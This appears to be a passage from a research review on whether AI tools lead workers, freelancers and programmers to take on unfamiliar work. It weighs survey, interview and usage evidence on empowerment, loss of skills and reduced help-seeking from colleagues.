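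The customer-support study's results on rare problems are its closest evidence on unfamiliar work. AI shortened chats by about 15 percent for the kinds of problem an agent had met least often, compared with 10 percent for the most common. Newer agents with AI were also less likely to quit. AI may therefore have made an unfamiliar job easier to stick with, but the researchers did not test whether agents would have volunteered for the harder chats.

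Relying on AI for familiar work could still affect people who move into a new field. If our programmer gets used to an AI finding the bugs in her Python, she may become less watchful, as the Polish doctors perhaps did, and miss more of the agent's mistakes in Rust.

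## Surveys and interviews at workplaces that use AI

Researchers can also ask people directly whether AI has led them to attempt work they would once have avoided. Such answers are less reliable than test results, but they can cover fears and abandoned plans that don't appear in records of code or publications. Some of the most detailed accounts come from Anthropic (2025). In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 records of work with Claude Code.

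### Work that nobody would have done

On average, staff said they used Claude in 59 percent of their work and that 27 percent of the work they did with it would not have happened otherwise. Multiplying the two averages suggests that about 16 percent of all their work would not have happened without Claude.

Only some of this extra work involved unfamiliar problems. The table lists the kinds of work that staff mentioned. Anthropic did not ask how familiar the work was, so the last column is a judgment based on the staff's examples.

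| Extra work | Why people had not done it | Unfamiliar? |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and tests | Tedious | Rarely |
| Small fixes, such as tidying badly structured code | Low priority | Rarely |
| Larger versions of existing projects | Too much work | Rarely |
| Useful extras, such as interactive charts | Not worth the time | Sometimes |
| Exploratory work | Too costly by hand | Sometimes |

Small fixes made up 8.6 percent of Claude Code tasks, but Anthropic gives no figures for the other kinds. We can't subtract 8.6 from 27, because the first figure is a share of recorded tasks and the second is people's estimate of their own work.

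In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire behind the study, staff estimated how much of their work with Claude no one would have done without it. That share includes overdue tests that an engineer writes in her best language and that would otherwise have gone unwritten, but not her first web page if a colleague would otherwise have built it. The share of unfamiliar work could therefore be lower or higher than 27 percent. Staff also answered in bands, such as 0–20 or 20–40 percent. If Anthropic used the middle of each band, the average of their exact estimates could be between 17 and 37 percent.

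### Less afraid to start

The interviews and written comments are better evidence of willingness than the 27 percent figure. One engineer reported being able to work on databases and user interfaces "where previously I would've been scared to touch stuff". Another said Claude greatly reduced the energy needed to start on a problem, which made them willing to tackle many more. A third said it helped them "persist on tasks that I previously would've given up on immediately". A senior engineer thought AI was making junior colleagues bolder in their choice of projects, though that is an observer's impression.

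All of this describes what people do when they have Claude, so it fits both the empowerment and the dependence hypotheses. One engineer who normally worked on the parts of programs that users don't see built a complex user interface, then told the surprised designers, "Claude did this - I just prompted it." Someone who gives Claude the credit may not become more confident about working alone.

Some staff used Claude for work outside their expertise, especially when the work was simple, while others kept to areas where they could check the result. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would have spotted the problem.

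### Less practice

Other staff thought they were losing skills or failing to acquire them. One said they were "for sure atrophying" as a software engineer, which would be deskilling. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asked AI how to use it, and so never became an expert. A third pointed out that people who debug by hand read a lot of code and documentation that does not solve the immediate problem but teaches them how the system works. Shen and Tamkin gave a similar explanation for why programmers learned less about Trio with AI.

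Some staff weren't worried about losing skills, either because they thought the skills would come back if needed or because Claude helped them learn faster. But people need coding skills to supervise Claude, so losing them could also make assisted work worse. A few staff solved some problems without Claude to keep their skills. One senior engineer had learned to program before AI and so could usually tell what a right answer should look like, but would have worried more as a beginner.

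Anthropic sells Claude, and the first item on the questionnaire was the respondent's name, so staff had reasons to be positive. But they spoke frankly about fading skills, which suggests that they did not simply praise the product. The sample is a bigger problem, because about half of the respondents answered a general invitation, and only 31 percent of the 207 people whom the researchers messaged directly took part. Anthropic interviewed the first 53 who responded and mostly does not report how many held each view. The questionnaire did not cover confidence or loss of skill, so the interview remarks show that staff have these experiences but not how common they are.

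Anthropic's staff are also early adopters with unusual expertise. The best models they had were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since surpassed. A stronger model could make people willing to attempt harder unfamiliar work while giving them even less practice.

### New tasks in other workplaces

Ye and Ranganathan, two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, saw a similar expansion during eight months at an American technology company with about 200 employees. They carried out more than 40 interviews there. In an interview with Counts, Ye describes people taking on work that someone else would have done or that perhaps nobody would have attempted. Product managers and designers began writing code, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership's *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*. Information Age's *AI is making us work harder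 not better* reports that workers trying such tasks often relied on feedback from AI instead of colleagues.

Employees often did this without anyone asking them to, which is good evidence of willingness. However, the researchers had no comparison group without AI. The enthusiasm also later left some people feeling busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. People who feel this way may become less willing to take on the next unfamiliar project, even if AI makes it feasible.

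Surveys give some idea of how common new tasks are. The most representative is Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), based on 2,021 American adults in March 2026. Among employed people who used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, 21 percent had started doing new tasks because of AI, and 27 percent said AI had replaced some of their existing tasks. About half of the employed people who had used AI in the past week belonged to this group. If half of all workers had used AI that week, as half of all adults had, the share of workers in this group who had started new tasks would be

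0.5 × 0.5 × 0.21 ≈ 5 percent of all workers.

Even those tasks could be familiar. Checking an AI-written summary might be a new task for someone who used to write the summaries. Epoch AI did not collect detailed examples.

Companies that sell AI tools report higher figures. In Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), 58 percent of 20,000 knowledge workers who used AI said they were producing work they could not have produced a year earlier. Some people would say that after any year of experience, even without AI. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Claude classified its users' written accounts of their experiences. Of those who mentioned an effect on productivity, 48 percent described a wider range of work and 40 percent described greater speed. One user, a landscaper, was building a music application, which is clearly an unfamiliar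 problem. But these Claude users chose to take part, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to do so.

Usage records avoid some of the problems of self-report. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analyses more than 800,000 messages from American ChatGPT users. Of the messages about tasks specific to an occupation, 43.5 percent concerned an occupation other than the user's own. These made up 16.8 percent of all work-related messages, most of which concerned general tasks such as writing or scheduling. OpenAI interprets this as people expanding their roles, but a salesperson who asks about a contract may only want to understand what the lawyer wrote. People may also have done many of these tasks before ChatGPT existed. The GitHub records, by contrast, compare the languages that developers used before and after they adopted an agent.

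### Do workers feel more skilled?

Survey results on skills differ widely, partly because of how the questions are worded. According to Fair Play Talks, 39 percent of people in a survey by the software company GoTo said that overdependence on AI was weakening their skills. In a survey of 1,012 employed Americans by the careers website Resume Now, 9 percent said AI had reduced how much they relied on their own skills, 36 percent said it had helped them learn faster or do more, and 55 percent reported no change. These answers add up to 100 percent, so people apparently had to choose one, and a programmer who had learned some Rust but become worse at Python could not have reported both.

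SurveyMonkey (2026) found that 56 percent of workers who used AI felt more confident in their skills, and that only 6 percent turned to AI first when they had a task. Its conclusion that workers show no signs of over-reliance goes too far, because someone who tries a task first can still accept a wrong answer from AI. Yu and colleagues also found in experiments that people misjudge how often they use AI.

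Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) links the survey answers of about 9,700 Claude users to their usage. Those who delegated the most felt that their skills were growing in value. They may be right about the job market, but employers can value someone's skill at directing AI even as that person's performance without it declines. None of these surveys tested what people could do without AI. Like Lee and colleagues' survey on critical thinking, they relied on self-reports.

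### Freelancers learning what clients want

Freelancers have to find their own training, and a bad review can lose them future work. In *From Producing to Validating*, Rajpal (2026) argues that freelancers use AI to explore unfamiliar skills but that market pressure makes them retreat from learning those skills in depth. This position paper draws on unpublished interviews and an earlier study that Rajpal co-wrote. That study, *Upskilling with Generative AI* (Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 71 freelancers and interviewed 20 of them. It recruited only people who had already used AI to learn, so the results can't show how many freelancers do so.

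Imteyaz and colleagues found that AI let freelancers explore new skills without showing clients or competitors what they did not yet know. One freelancer asked ChatGPT for an overview of Go, a programming language. Others had it break a skill into small daily steps that they could fit around paid work. Being able to learn privately could make freelancers more willing to start learning something new, even if they would not yet accept a paid job that required it.

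What the freelancers learned depended heavily on their clients. One had to learn a different project-management program for each of three clients. Another was still mastering Google's advertising system when demand arose for TikTok's. Imteyaz and colleagues call this "learning-as-survival", as opposed to learning for long-term growth. But the study has no comparable interviews from before AI, when freelancers also had to follow demand. It is therefore stronger evidence that market pressure discourages learning in depth than that AI has made this worse.

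Rajpal suggests one way AI could weaken freelancers' writing skills. Clients generate routine text themselves, then pay freelancers less to correct it, so a writer spends hours removing errors instead of writing. She could lose some of her writing skill, though she might get better at correcting drafts, as the senior patent lawyers seem to have done. Rajpal accepts that correction takes skill, but expects clients to undervalue it and predicts that AI will eventually take it over.

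Freelancers who learned something from AI often struggled to prove it, because clients wanted certificates or past work. Some took formal courses mainly for the certificate. A freelancer may therefore be willing and able to take on an unfamiliar kind of work but still fail to get hired for it.

### Asking colleagues for help

One Anthropic employee said they now took 80 to 90 percent of their questions to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff asked fewer questions, though they seemed to learn faster. About half of those interviewed saw no change in how their teams worked together.

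*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI use itself reduces requests for help. In the study, 248 American knowledge workers imagined preparing a presentation due that day. Nearly all read ten versions of the situation, eight with AI and two without. After each, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback. AI lowered the average rating by 0.24 points.

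| Task | Change in rating with AI |
|---|---|
| Coming up with ideas | −0.41 |
| Getting feedback on the work | −0.26 |
| Seeking reassurance | −0.17 |
| Finding information | −0.12 |

The last two changes could be due to chance. It made no clear difference whether people imagined AI assisting them or doing the whole task. By contrast, asking for explanations and delegating seem to have quite different effects on learning. Chow and colleagues suggest that either kind of help can leave people feeling they need nothing more from a colleague.

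Whether colleagues could see the conversation with AI mattered more. Ratings were 0.31 points lower when AI use was private than when it was visible. About half of the AI versions were private, so the average fall of 0.24 points works out to roughly 0.39 for private use and 0.09 for visible use. Some participants said a visible conversation would save them from explaining everything and show that they had already tried.

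These effects are modest, and they concern what people said they would do in an imaginary office. Chow and colleagues also chose people who used AI several times a week and did not distrust it, so other workers might respond differently. Colleagues may also become less available to help. SurveyMonkey found that 23 percent of workers who used AI had told a colleague to ask AI before coming to them. Atlassian's *New research reveals how AI is making jobs bigger* (2026) found that the heaviest AI users were twice as likely as others to handle specialised tasks without involving an expert.

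### When AI cannot solve the problem

Asking colleagues fewer routine questions may do no harm and leaves them more time for difficult ones. One Anthropic employee depended on their team 80 percent less than before but said the remaining 20 percent was crucial. People working on unfamiliar problems may need that remaining help most and find it hardest to get. They first have to notice that the AI's answer is inadequate, but Chow and colleagues point out that novices may mistake fluent writing for deep understanding. They then need to know whom to ask.

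Suppose our programmer's Rust server keeps freezing and none of the agent's fixes work. A colleague who knows Rust might see that the whole design is wrong. If she had asked him small questions from the start, he would know the project and might have warned her earlier. If she first approaches him after three months, she has to explain everything and admit that she does not understand her own code. She may abandon the server instead for lack of help, though it would look as if she had not persisted.

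The freelancers' experiences suggest what help from a person can add. One won a job involving state employment rules after a friend who worked in human resources explained them. The freelancer knew where the advice came from, whereas similar advice from AI would have needed checking. Another looked up basic questions online and saved complex ones for people with experience.

None of these studies followed people until they met a problem that AI could not solve, so the studies do not show how often losing touch with coworkers leaves someone stuck. Using AI where coworkers can see it might keep them involved, but Chow and colleagues warn that this could also shift the work onto the helper, who may have to read a long conversation with AI to find out what the question is.
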